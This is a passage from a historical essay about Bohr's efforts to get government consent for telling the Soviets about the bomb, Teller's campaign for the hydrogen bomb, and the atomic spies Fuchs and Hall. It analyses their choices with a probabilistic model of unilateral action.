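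Bohr had more support among Roosevelt's advisers than he could have known. Bush feared that a close partnership with Britain, formed without considering the rest of the world, might badly damage relations with Russia. He and James Conant, the president of Harvard and his colleague in running wartime science, had sent Stimson a paper on postwar control a few days earlier. But Bush didn't want to say any of this in front of Cherwell.

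### Three chances to tell

Bohr could have told the Soviets about the bomb much more easily than he could persuade two heads of government to do it. In the spring of 1944 he received a letter in London from Kapitza inviting him to the Soviet Union. In an interview with WGBH, an American public broadcaster, Kapitza's son recalled that the letter had come through diplomatic channels about a week before Bohr saw Churchill, and that the British knew all about it.

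Bohr and the British secret service agreed that the letter might be a veiled invitation to work on a Soviet bomb, and they wrote the reply together. Bohr wrote that he was in Britain and America to prepare for international scientific cooperation after the war, and that he regretted he could not come at present. Bush's note of the White House meeting confirms that American and British officials knew he had declined.

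A single indiscreet sentence in that reply could have told the Soviets what Bohr wanted them to know, but it would have defeated his purpose. He hoped the news would build trust because the two governments had chosen to share it, and a leak would have shown only that they had tried to keep it secret. The value of the disclosure depended almost entirely on who made it, so Bohr had a strong reason not to act alone even if he was certain the Soviets ought to know.

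When Einstein heard that Bohr had failed to persuade the two leaders, he suggested that he and Bohr inform leading scientists in the key countries themselves. According to Byers, Bohr declined because he thought they should keep to the wartime security rules.

Bohr still came under suspicion. Aaserud thinks that the letter from Kapitza alarmed the two leaders more than Bohr's talk with Frankfurter did, even though Bohr had drafted his answer with British intelligence. On 23 September Bush discussed the matter with General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush reports that neither he nor Groves saw much danger that Bohr would be indiscreet about the more secret parts of the work.

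Soviet intelligence arranged the third chance after the war. By November 1945 Bohr was back in Copenhagen. According to *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr* (Beria, 1945), the Soviet secret police sent a party to Denmark because Bohr was famous for favouring the international exchange of scientific results. Their pretext was a search for scientific equipment that the Germans had stolen. Yakov Terletsky, a physicist working for the secret police, called on Bohr on 14 and 16 November with questions that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, had helped to prepare. Bohr may also have been in some physical danger that autumn. Physics World's *Secret files reveal plan to kidnap Bohr* describes British documents about a Russian plan to abduct him.

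The Soviet record, in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (1945), contains 22 questions and answers. Bohr said he had never seen a production plant and had taken no part in the engineering. Asked how many neutrons each type of nucleus releases when it splits, he said more than two, and when pressed for exact numbers, he said he couldn't give any. He thought the bombs dropped on Japan were "evidently" made of plutonium or uranium-235 and said only the military could know which. He passed on some hearsay, for instance that American engineers removed plutonium from their reactors about once a week. When Terletsky asked about protection from atomic bombs, Bohr responded with a speech on international control.

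Terletsky's last question was whether the bomb's explosion used extreme compression. Bohr replied that there was "no need for this". But the implosion bomb depended on compression, and Bohr had worked at Los Alamos while his colleagues were developing it. If the record is accurate, he either misunderstood the question or deliberately steered Terletsky away from the most valuable secret he knew.

These meetings became controversial in 1994, when Pavel Sudoplatov, a retired Soviet intelligence officer who had helped run the operation, published his memoirs. He claimed that Terletsky had told Bohr about a Soviet reactor that would not work, and that Bohr had explained how to fix it. He also accused Oppenheimer, Fermi and Szilard of helping Soviet agents. The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists had founded to campaign for control of the bomb, collected replies from physicists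 and historians, who found the chapter containing these claims full of errors. The Federation argued that Bohr had given Terletsky little more than what was in the Smyth report, which the American government had already published.

In Time's *Did Oppenheimer Really Help Moscow*, Bohr's son Aage, who was at the meeting, insists that his father gave away no technical secrets. Scholars who had read Terletsky's account told the magazine that he had called the meeting a failure. Later in 1994, the Cold War International History Project's *Bulletin* published the original report to Stalin. None of the 22 questions in it is about a failed Soviet reactor, and the first Soviet reactor did not start until December 1946.

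Terletsky's superiors had every reason to make the mission look productive, so the report's lack of content suggests that they learned little. The visit may still have been useful to them. Kurchatov (1945), in *Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning*, wrote that Bohr's answer on uranium separation had completely satisfied the specialist who wanted it, and he asked three theorists to analyse one remark about the efficiency of the bomb. The article *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* argues that Kurchatov designed the questioning to exploit the idealism of Manhattan Project scientists. Beria's memo supports that account of Soviet intentions, but it isn't evidence that Bohr gave them what they wanted, and by then they had much better sources inside Los Alamos.

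### Teller's two answers

Teller first had to decide how far a scientist should press his views on the government when Szilard asked him to support the petition to Truman. He declined in a letter of July 1945, telling Szilard that he had no hope of clearing his conscience because they were working on something so terrible that no protest could save their souls. He wrote that the accident of having made the bomb did not entitle them to a say in how the country used it. He thought the best hope was to let people know the facts, so that they would see that another war would be fatal, and that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince them. He later said that he had wanted to help Szilard but that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it.

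If making a weapon gives a scientist no right to a voice in its use, it is hard to see why it should give him a voice in whether to build the next one. After August 1949, Teller argued about far more than what was technically possible and how long it would take, including what the Soviet Union would do if it got a hydrogen bomb first. He could have replied that he was giving a technical opinion, but that would not have covered all of his arguments.

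The principle of conformity limits what people do on their own, not what they say to those who decide, so it does not require the silence that Teller recommended in 1945. Szilard in 1945 and Teller in 1949 wanted opposite things, but both behaved properly in that they left the decision to others.

### The advice of October 1949

After the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb from the Army, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the committee's meeting in Washington at the end of October 1949. Seven other members came: Conant, Fermi, Rabi, the physicists Lee DuBridge and Oliver Buckley, the metallurgist Cyril Smith and the engineer Hartley Rowe. Glenn Seaborg, who had helped discover plutonium, was in Sweden. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect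 but could not conclude that the country should not go ahead.

All eight of those present opposed an all-out effort, even though they gave a determined programme a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They objected that a hydrogen bomb could be made as large as anyone liked, which made it a weapon for killing civilians on an enormous scale. Six of them signed a majority statement that the "extreme dangers to mankind" wholly outweighed any military advantage. Fermi and Rabi wrote a separate statement calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted countries to pledge not to develop it. Instruments could detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, and the United States would still have its atomic bombs to deter an attack.

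The Federation of American Scientists, in a newsletter essay fiercely critical of Teller, writes that Fermi and Rabi went further than the majority. They did in their moral language, but their policy was more cautious. The majority wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever anyone else did, while Fermi and Rabi made renunciation depend on the Soviet response.

The committee could only advise, and the people it advised did not agree with one another.

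| Who | Position on the hydrogen bomb, late 1949 to January 1950 |
|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee | All eight members present against an all-out effort. Seaborg, absent, reluctantly unable to oppose it |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Three against (David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike, Henry Smyth), two in favour (Lewis Strauss, Gordon Dean) |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | In favour of finding out whether it would work |
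| Special committee for the President | Dean Acheson, for the State Department, and Louis Johnson, for Defense, in favour. Lilienthal signed the recommendation with strong reservations |

The supporters did not wait for the committee's verdict. Ernest Lawrence and another Berkeley physicist, Luis Alvarez, went to Washington in October to make the case to officials and members of Congress. Teller went to see Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. McMahon and Strauss each wrote to Truman urging him to go ahead. On 1 November another senator, Edwin Johnson, let slip on television that American scientists were trying to build a bomb many times more powerful than the one dropped on Nagasaki. Johnson needed nobody's permission to say this, and his remark made it much harder for Truman to refuse quietly.

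Truman met his special committee on 31 January 1950. By Lilienthal's account, the meeting took seven minutes. The President asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and concluded that he had no choice. The same day, he announced that he had told the commission to continue its work on "all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

### Looking for an official who will say yes

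The Federation of American Scientists concludes that one determined scientist could defeat the agreed view of his colleagues by appealing to frightened politicians. By its account, Germany's atomic scientists had quietly agreed during the war to play down the bomb. If an imaginary physicist it calls "Tellerberg" had been among them, he could have promised the Nazi leadership a bomb in six months and accused his colleagues of stalling, forcing them to get to work. Many historians doubt that the Germans ever had such an agreement, but the argument still applies to any group that relies on its members' silence, as Szilard found in 1939.

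If an advocate can choose whom to ask, the curse may move from scientists to officials. Suppose five officials can each order a project worth −1, and their errors are independent. A scientist who is willing to ask all five has a 58 per cent chance of finding at least one who says yes, the same as if the five had thought of the project themselves. He doesn't have to deceive anyone, and he can stop asking as soon as somebody agrees.

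McMahon was a receptive person to ask. Lilienthal talked to him in late 1949 and wrote a diary entry summing up McMahon's view of the Russians as "blow them off the face of the earth, quick". An official with that view will judge a bigger bomb more favourably than most people would, so an advocate of the bomb has good reason to approach him first.

But McMahon could only press Truman to order a hydrogen bomb. If any of the five officials can pass a proposal to a president, who then judges it independently, the chance that a bad one goes ahead is about 9 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for a president acting on his own, because two people have to approve it. So an advocate does little harm by picking a friendly messenger, provided that whoever makes the final decision judges the proposal independently.

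Truman's judgement was only partly independent of the advocates. Hardly anyone outside the weapons programme had both the clearance and the knowledge of physics to check a claim about the hydrogen bomb, so he depended on the people inside it. Teller was the most committed of them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in 1946 the physicist Robert Serber thought a report by Teller on the bomb was so "incredibly optimistic" that it would mislead its readers, and the two of them toned it down. Three months later Serber discovered that Teller had restored the original version. In 1952 Hans Bethe told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that every important point of the 1946 programme had been wrong.

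An advocate can also weaken the checks on himself by removing other advisers. The newsletter quotes an FBI report in which Teller says he would do "most anything" to get Oppenheimer off the General Advisory Committee. He later asked the FBI not to let his fellow scientists see what he had said. This came after Truman's decision and cannot have influenced it. But trying to remove an adviser goes well beyond persuasion, because a president who hears only one side has less to judge by, even though he remains free to refuse.

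Asking repeatedly works much like having several officials to choose from. If an advocate takes a project worth −1 to three successive governments that judge it independently, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will approve it. Teller had been working on the hydrogen bomb since 1942. A government that rejected it could reconsider the next year, but nobody could undo a successful test.

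Bohr too was persistent and looked for sympathetic people. He worked through Anderson, Halifax, Frankfurter, Cherwell and Dale, and took his proposal for openness back to American statesmen in 1946 and 1948 before making it public in 1950. Szilard did the same. In the spring of 1945 Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but Roosevelt died with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then tried to reach Truman through an acquaintance with connections in Kansas City. According to Byers, Szilard got an appointment with James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought that possession of the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Approaching several influential people is ordinary politics, and a rule against it would have stopped Bohr and Szilard as well as Teller.

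In Langosco's summary, Burja and Lerangis draw a much bleaker lesson from Bohr and Szilard, that people can reliably influence a decision only if they make it themselves. Langosco finds a weaker version more convincing, that an adviser needs to understand the institutions he deals with. Ramiro, a commenter on his post, points out that politicians had no reason to treat physicists as authorities on how to use the bomb, and that scientists have succeeded elsewhere when their conclusions were closer to governments' interests. Teller fits Ramiro's explanation. He was no better connected than Bohr, who had met both Roosevelt and Churchill, but he was offering a frightened government a weapon, while Bohr was asking two governments at war to give up a secret.

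If so, the bias came more from what officials wanted to hear than from how many scientists could approach them, and restraint by the scientists would have done little to correct it. Even if everyone with Teller's views had kept quiet out of respect for the committee's eight votes, Strauss, McMahon and the Joint Chiefs would still have supported the hydrogen bomb.

It is hard to say how much difference Teller made. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told the Federation of American Scientists that the hydrogen bomb had to be invented, whereas the atomic bomb had more or less been discovered. He thought the invention might have taken fifty years without someone as determined as Teller. According to the federation's newsletter, the Soviets built their own after hearing of Teller's project, but some of its own evidence suggests otherwise. In June 1948 the Soviet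 leadership ordered an investigation of the hydrogen bomb, in which Andrei Sakharov took part, and Kurchatov made the weapon a priority within months of the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, before Truman made his decision. Espionage had encouraged the Soviet work, so it was not wholly independent of Teller's. Still, an American refusal in January 1950 would have come after the Soviets had started.

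### What a president can weigh

Even if Teller's campaign tipped the balance, the committee existed to advise, and Truman had the legal authority to decide. He also had to judge questions on which eight scientists and engineers had no special knowledge, such as how the Soviets would respond to American restraint, what allies would think, and whether voters would forgive a president who had let Stalin build the hydrogen bomb first. The committee's strongest arguments were about morality and diplomacy. Its members were entitled to make them, but knowing how a bomb works didn't make them experts on either subject. Truman would have been wrong to treat their unanimity as binding.

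This reply assumes that presidents consider these things, and in 1944 Bush doubted that Roosevelt was doing so. After the White House meeting he wrote to Conant that postwar policy on the bomb deserved "some of the best possible minds" the President could find, and that he greatly feared Roosevelt was proceeding without them. Roosevelt had been discussing postwar arrangements with Churchill before consulting Stimson and his other usual advisers. Bush thought Roosevelt had done the same with the political clauses of the Quebec Agreement. He wanted these advisers to insist on giving their advice even if nobody asked for it.

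Truman did much better in this respect. He had the views of the scientists, the divided commission, the military and two cabinet departments, and about three months to consider them. The meeting lasted only seven minutes, but he had read a good deal beforehand. The public knew very little, and only a handful of people had been able to argue against the project with knowledge of the facts. Truman's order and the Hyde Park memorandum were both lawful, but Truman had heard the case against his order, while Roosevelt seems to have initialled the memorandum without consulting the people who could have told him what Bohr was actually proposing.

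The scientists who lost the argument in 1950 accepted the decision. Fermi, who had called the hydrogen bomb evil a few months earlier, went to Los Alamos that summer to work on it. He and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated that Teller's design would probably not burn.

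## Fuchs and Hall, who needed no one's consent

Fuchs and Hall told only people who wanted the information, so no Allied official had a chance to refuse them. Roosevelt and Churchill, by contrast, could refuse Bohr, and Truman could have refused Teller. Fuchs made contact through another communist, and Hall relied on Saville Sax, his former Harvard roommate, but either man could have looked for another helper if his first had backed out.

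Both men started with an aim close to Bohr's. In his confession, excerpted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs says he first meant only to tell the Russians "that work on the atomic bomb was going on". Hall, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944*, likewise described planning "a brief encounter with a Soviet agent" just to reveal that the project existed. Bohr asked two heads of government to disclose that fact and kept it to himself when they refused, whereas Fuchs and Hall disclosed it without asking and went on to explain how the bomb worked.

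### What they passed on and what became of them

Fuchs began spying for the Soviet Union soon after he joined the British programme. A Soviet intelligence file quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* describes him as a source since August 1941. Fuchs told Jim Skardon, his MI5 interrogator, that he had begun in mid-1942. The file is probably more reliable, since Soviet officers wrote it during the war and Fuchs was speaking from memory eight years later.

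From late 1943, Fuchs worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the uranium-235 needed for a bomb from ordinary uranium, and passed on the theory behind it. At Los Alamos he gave away the principle of the plutonium bomb, an act he later called "the worst I have done". After the war he became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research laboratory, and kept passing on information, though more selectively, until February or March 1949.

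MI5 learned about Fuchs from Venona, an American project that decoded some of the telegrams Soviet intelligence had sent in the 1940s. Prosecutors could not use these telegrams without revealing that the Americans could read them. As The National Archives notes, the case against Fuchs rested entirely on his confession, which he signed on 27 January 1950. Four days later, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff report for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the White House said the President had not yet heard about Fuchs when he made that decision. A court sentenced Fuchs to fourteen years in prison, the maximum for passing secrets to a country that was an ally at the time. He served a little over nine, then moved to East Germany and became deputy director of a nuclear research institute.

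Hall came to Los Alamos in 1944, straight from Harvard. On leave in New York that autumn, he met a Soviet agent named Sergei Kurnakov and gave him a report on the project. A decoded telegram of 12 November reports the meeting and gives Hall's real name and age, according to the Independent's *Obituary* of him. Ord dates Hall's description of the implosion bomb to October. But Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel, the journalists who wrote the 1997 book *Bombshell* about him, place it at a later meeting in New Mexico, where Hall gave Sax a written account to take to New York. They also conclude that Hall told the Soviets about implosion before Fuchs did. By May 1945 Hall had supplied a list of eight project sites and a short description of four ways to separate uranium, according to a Soviet message quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall*.

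The FBI questioned Hall in 1951. He admitted nothing, and the bureau had no evidence it could use in court. In the Los Angeles Times' *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets* (1999), he remembers expecting handcuffs at every step from the interview to the lift, but nobody followed him. He became a successful biophysicist, moved to Cambridge in England in 1962, and died there in 1999 without being charged, although the United States had published the telegrams a few years earlier. Fuchs, exposed by the same codebreaking, had confessed and gone to prison. The Bulwark's *A Misleading New Portrait of an Atomic Spy* reports that Hall seriously considered confessing twice, and that his wife Joan talked him out of it both times.

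### Hall's case against an American monopoly

Hall gave several explanations for what he did over fifty years, and they varied. The earliest is in Kurnakov's report of their meeting. Kurnakov asked why he wanted to give American secrets to the Soviet Union, and Hall replied that no other country "could be entrusted with such a terrible thing". But since nobody could take the bomb away from the other countries, he thought the Soviets should know about it and keep up with its progress. Otherwise they would arrive at the peace conference as "a blackmailed power".

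In 1947 he told Joan he had been afraid that the United States would become very reactionary after the war. In later accounts he said that he had expected the Depression to return and feared that it would bring American fascists to power. Taken together, his reasons make the following argument:

1. A depression after the war might lead to a fascist government in the United States.
2. If that government alone had the bomb, it could dictate to the rest of the world.
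3. The Soviet Union would not abuse the bomb in this way.
4. Nobody could blackmail the Soviets if they knew about the American work and kept up with it.
5. Staying silent was also a decision, and it would be better to make a serious mistake than to fail to act out of timidity.

Hall later admitted he had been wrong about the Soviet state. At 71 he described his younger self as "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself", but he still thought the "brash youth had the right end of the stick". To keep his conclusion without trusting the Soviet Union, he needed a different argument from the one he gave Kurnakov. He had to claim that two armed powers will restrain each other even if neither is trustworthy, which may be true.

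The Bulwark goes further and argues that Hall's original explanation had nothing to do with peace, and that he would have left Stalin with the only bomb if he could. His words to Kurnakov suggest that he would have preferred this. But he also mentioned the fear of blackmail in the same reply, so he did not invent the case against an American monopoly afterwards. Hall was also trying to win over a suspicious officer, who then had to convince his own superiors, so either man may have exaggerated Hall's loyalty.

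Hall never thought an American fascist government was likely. In a 1997 memorandum he described it as a danger that "probably wouldn't happen anyhow". Guarding against an unlikely disaster can be sensible if the precaution carries little risk. But Hall's precaution risked another unlikely disaster, since Stalin might use the bomb to dictate to his neighbours, and Hall seems to have given that possibility no weight. The Bulwark points out that anyone who looked could have learned about Stalin's crimes at the time, so the criticism does not depend on hindsight.

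Hall's view about timidity comes from Joan's later recollection. He was right that staying silent is a choice with consequences. But the curse is a reason for someone who is unsure to lean towards restraint, and Hall leaned towards acting.

### Fuchs's confidence in Moscow

In the part of his confession that the prosecution read out in court, Fuchs said that he had "complete confidence in Russian policy" and believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to the death. He said he had no hesitation in giving all the information he had.

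1. Soviet policy was right, and he could trust it.
2. The Western Allies wanted the Soviet Union to bleed.
3. The Soviet Union was therefore entitled to anything he knew that could help it.

This argument would have justified helping the Soviets gain a nuclear monopoly as much as helping them catch up, so it is not an argument for a balance of power.

His suspicion of the West had some basis. The Federation of American Scientists recalls that two days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Truman, then a senator, proposed helping whichever side was losing so that the two sides would kill as many of each other as possible. But his remark was not Allied policy, and the Allies were soon sending the Soviet Union large amounts of aid.

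Fuchs justified his spying mostly by his trust in Moscow, which he lost slowly. After the war he came to disapprove of many Soviet actions and started to hold some information back. Eventually he decided that he could not go on without being sure that he was doing right. He missed one meeting because he was ill and chose not to go to the next, after about seven years of passing secrets. Hall also changed his mind about the Soviet Union, but he still believed that he had been right to pass secrets.

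### Did they judge for themselves, and for everyone?

Hall fits the model's premise that everyone aims at the common good. He volunteered, took a serious risk and thought he was helping ordinary people everywhere. In his 1997 memorandum he wrote that he "wasn't acting against the intentions of the US people", and described himself as part of a broad democratic front.

Fuchs is a harder case. He also hoped for a better world, but he expected Soviet communism to build it. Someone could have agreed with him about every likely effect of the leak and still thought it a terrible idea. To that extent, he and his colleagues disagreed about values, and pooling their estimates would not have settled that disagreement.

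Neither man did it for money. Fuchs's courier offered him $1,500 and reported that he "turned it down cold", although Fuchs took smaller sums at other times. The Joint Committee's staff concluded that Soviet officers pressed small payments on their sources mainly to compromise them. The staff also suggested vanity, emotional immaturity and too little contact with the liberal arts as explanations for the spying. The last of these explains very little, because many physicists who kept the secret must also have neglected the liberal arts.

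Fuchs made his own decision to contact the Soviets, but his judgement was not really independent. In 1939 he had doubts about Stalin's pact with Hitler, but he came to accept that Russia had signed it to gain time. When his opinion conflicted with Moscow's, he changed his. His estimate of what the Soviet Union would do with a bomb therefore came largely from the Soviet Union itself.

Hall was more independent, though not entirely. Cecil Phillips, a former Venona codebreaker, told PBS that Hall was a "walk-in", meaning nobody had recruited him, but that "he certainly felt he was a Communist". At Harvard, Hall had belonged to a left-wing society named after the American communist John Reed. Sax, the friend who helped him, was a party member.

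If two people trust Stalin for the same reasons, their agreement is little better evidence than one opinion. Nearly all the known atomic spies shared communist sympathies, so a mistake about the Soviet state would have misled them all together. If their errors had been independent, the decisions of several physicists at different laboratories to help the Soviets might have suggested that they were right.

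Secrecy made such mistakes harder to correct. Fuchs said he kept his mind in two compartments, one for his friendships and one for his politics, and called this a "controlled schizophrenia". He could therefore enjoy his colleagues' company for years without giving them any chance to argue with him. He said that most of the English people he had known before joining the project were left-wing. At Harwell he met people of all kinds, and he admired the "deep rooted firmness" of many of them. He was still a spy when he met them, but his confidence in the Soviet Union was already weakening.

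### How many could have leaked, and how many did

According to the Joint Committee's staff, about 200,000 people worked on the American, British and Canadian projects, but only "a few hundred" of them could have given the Soviets wide-ranging information of real importance. Most of the rest did not know they were working on a bomb. The figure of a few hundred is a much better starting point than the total number of scientists for judging how many people could have done what Fuchs and Hall did. It is rough, though, because the staff did not explain how they arrived at it.

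They knew of three people who had certainly passed secrets while working on the project: Fuchs, the British physicist Allan Nunn May and David Greenglass, the Los Alamos machinist. They also counted Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had vanished behind the Iron Curtain in 1950, although they had no proof he had spied before he left. Their report doesn't mention Hall.

| Who | His job | Who made the first approach | The reason he gave |
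|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Theoretical physicist in New York and at Los Alamos | He did | Complete confidence in Soviet policy |
| Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | He did, with Sax's help | An American monopoly would be dangerous |
| Nunn May | Physicist on the Anglo-Canadian project | Soviet officers in Canada | The United States should not be alone in developing atomic energy |
| Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Soviet agents, through his family | Two great powers with the bomb would offset each other |

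Later disclosures added more spies to the list. doc.surf's *Theodore Hall* mentions Oscar Seborer, whose work for the Soviets at Los Alamos came to light only recently. The Independent adds the British civil servant John Cairncross and the British diplomat Donald Maclean, and says that at least two spies in the Manhattan Project remain unidentified. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval* describes a Soviet military intelligence agent who ended up at the Oak Ridge uranium plant through what one historian calls "a lucky hit". Koval does not fit the model at all, because he was already working for the Soviets and did not have to decide whether to start.

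The Federation of American Scientists cites two estimates of about ten atomic spies, one by a historian of Soviet espionage in 1955 and the other from Soviet intelligence sources in the 1990s. Retired intelligence officers have some incentive to exaggerate their successes. At least five people inside the project (Fuchs, Hall, Nunn May, Greenglass and Seborer) leaked secrets without having been sent there to spy.

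If 300 people had useful access and five of them leaked, one person in sixty did so. If each person had that chance of leaking and decided independently, the chance of at least one leak was more than 99 per cent. This estimate is partly circular, because the rate comes from the leaks that happened. But even if each person had only a one in a thousand chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would still have been 26 per cent. To keep it below 10 per cent, each person's chance would have had to be less than about 1 in 2,850.

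Halving the number of people with access would not have helped much either. If each person has a one in sixty chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of 150 people leaks is still 92 per cent. The project also needed most of these people to build the bomb.

In reality, the risk was not spread evenly. Suppose ten of the 300 were committed communists, each with an even chance of leaking, and nobody else would have leaked. The average rate is the same, and a leak is again almost certain, but keeping out those ten would prevent it. Officials had some warning about Fuchs. The British government knew in 1941 that German secret police reports called him a communist, but could not check the claim. The Americans accepted British assurances about his loyalty without further inquiry.

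Soviet recruiters also raised the odds that someone would act. In the model, people think of the act for themselves, but a recruiter can seek out the optimists. Soviet officers knew that Nunn May was both a communist and a well-placed scientist before they approached him. Greenglass gave them a list of people at Los Alamos who he thought might be willing to help.

A recruiter can also change somebody's mind. Greenglass first told his wife that he would not do it. After his family argued with him, he decided overnight that if both great powers had the bomb they would offset each other, and that this might be "the best road to peace".

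### Two men who did not know about each other

An agent is *decisive* if his choice settles the outcome because nobody else will act. Hall was not decisive about what he originally planned to reveal, because Fuchs had already been telling the Soviets about the bomb project for at least two years when Hall met Kurnakov in the autumn of 1944. If Hall had kept to his "brief encounter", Moscow would have learned almost nothing new from him.

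According to Gusterson (2023), an anthropologist who studies nuclear weapons scientists, Hall did not know that Fuchs was passing on similar information from the same laboratory. He had no way of knowing, because Soviet intelligence kept its sources apart. Nunn May and Pontecorvo knew each other in Montreal, and Fuchs and Pontecorvo knew each other at Harwell, but the Joint Committee's staff thought it very likely that none of the three knew the others were spies.

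If Hall had known that about one in sixty of the people with useful access would leak, he could have calculated that his chance of being the only leaker was less than 1 per cent. If he had put the rate at one in a thousand, he would have calculated a 74 per cent chance. Someone thinking of breaking the law to change history should therefore think hard about how likely his colleagues are to do the same. He bears the full risk of prison either way, but he may accomplish little if somebody else has already leaked the secret.

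Spying also makes it hard to learn from other people's restraint. Scientists can see that nobody has published a dangerous paper, but they can't tell whether someone has secretly leaked information. Hall could not conclude that his colleagues thought telling the Soviets was a mistake, because some of them might already have done so. The silence of the others would not have shown that they opposed it either. Many had probably never considered it, and others may have kept quiet only because they had promised to or were afraid of prison.

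In 1947 a Soviet agent asked Fuchs about "the tritium bomb", a reference to work on the hydrogen bomb. The wording surprised him and, together with an earlier question about a different method of separating uranium, made him suspect that the Russians had other sources. If someone else was already supplying the information, his own contribution mattered less than he had thought, but he answered the question and kept passing information for more than a year.

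An additional spy could make the leak more valuable to the Soviets even if he told them nothing new, because they had to decide whether to believe it. In the basic model, by contrast, once one person has acted it makes no difference whether others do the same. Soviet intelligence at first feared that Hall was an FBI plant, and Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, probably used Fuchs's information to check Hall's. The two men had never compared notes, so their matching reports were more credible together than either was alone.

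### Dividing the credit and the blame

The Soviets would have learned the secret of the plutonium bomb even if only one of Fuchs and Hall had talked. Fuchs gave them the implosion design in 1945, and Greenglass gave them a cruder version. Hall also gave them the design, but without Fuchs they would have learned much less about gaseous diffusion.

But anyone who excuses Hall on these grounds cannot also credit him with ending the American monopoly. His wife, Joan Hall, wrote that he and Fuchs, along with the people who worked for control by legal means, "probably helped to stave off a violent crisis for several decades". That claim is much weaker for Hall alone than for all of them together.

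The same applies to accusations. The Joint Committee's staff wrote that Fuchs had "accomplished greater damage than any other spy" in the history of nations. They blamed him for revealing the design of the plutonium bomb without accounting for Hall, who had begun to reveal it first. The FBI had identified Hall only the year before, and the evidence against him was secret.

The staff thought that the known spies had together saved the Soviet programme at least eighteen months, and Gusterson estimates that Fuchs and Hall saved it about two years. If each man is responsible only for what would not have happened without him, neither is responsible for most of that time, because the other would have supplied the same information. It seems fairer to divide responsibility for the information they both supplied, and to give Fuchs a larger share overall because he also passed on so much about gaseous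 diffusion.

Each man is fully responsible for his decision, however one divides the consequences between them. Hall did not know that Fuchs existed. If he believed he was ending the American monopoly by himself, he also accepted the risk that a Soviet bomb would be a disaster. Fuchs's spying made Hall's act less important than Hall thought, but it did not make Hall's decision more careful.

### Colleagues who argued in the open

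Many scientists at Los Alamos disliked the idea of a permanent American monopoly. Hans Bethe, Fuchs's superior there, remembered conversations about sharing scientific results between countries. Fuchs neither pushed the idea nor held back from it, Bethe said. "He was like one of the rest of us." Fuchs was one of the men most determined to share the secret, but he hardly argued for sharing it, since speaking out might have drawn attention to him. As a result, his colleagues never heard his real case and could not tell him what was wrong with it.

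Bohr and Szilard took their arguments to people who could reject them. After the war, many atomic scientists joined them in campaigning publicly for international control of the bomb. The Federation of American Scientists calls the spies "arrogators of the left" because they took for themselves a decision that belonged to others. It also calls Teller an "arrogator of the right". That is less convincing, since Truman made the decision Teller wanted.

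Nunn May seems to have regarded spying as a substitute for open international control. He called the affair "extremely painful" and said he had done it for the safety of mankind. In 1945 he stopped meeting Soviet agents, explaining that secrecy was no longer appropriate when governments were releasing information and might agree on satisfactory control. If he was sincere, he had given up on open control before anybody had seriously tried it. But the Joint Committee's staff thought he had lied about how much he gave away, so his account of his motives also deserves some caution.

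The open route was much harder for Hall than for Bohr. No president would have given an appointment to a nineteen-year-old, and a junior physicist who asked too many questions about telling the Russians might have lost his job. He could still have asked the general question without revealing what he had in mind, since older colleagues were already discussing scientific exchange. Some of them would probably have shared his fear of an American monopoly and questioned his trust in Stalin. According to Joan Hall, he debated the problem in his own mind.

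## Whether the leaks to the Soviet Union did harm or good

A rule that stopped Fuchs and Hall would have done good only if their leaks were a mistake. If the leaks prevented an atomic war, keeping the two men quiet would have been a catastrophe, however sensible the rule looked in 1944. Whether the leaks did harm or good depends on how much sooner the Soviet Union got its bomb because of the spies, and on what difference getting it sooner made.

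### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union would almost certainly have built a bomb without the leaks. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* gives two reasons. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. As late as May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority.

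At most, then, the spies helped the Soviet Union get the bomb sooner. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a November 1950 newspaper report in Papers Past, gives an early estimate of how much sooner, by Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article on Holloway's book, gives a later one. The highest estimate comes from a biography of Melita Norwood, a British communist who spied for Moscow. History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme* calls the biography controversial.

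| Who made the estimate | Time saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, 1950 | One to two years, by Fuchs alone | His judgement as head of the American programme |
| Joint Committee's staff, 1951 | At least 18 months | What the same information would have been worth to the Americans early in the war |
| Holloway's book, 1994 | About two to three years | A Soviet bomb in 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, instead of 1949 |
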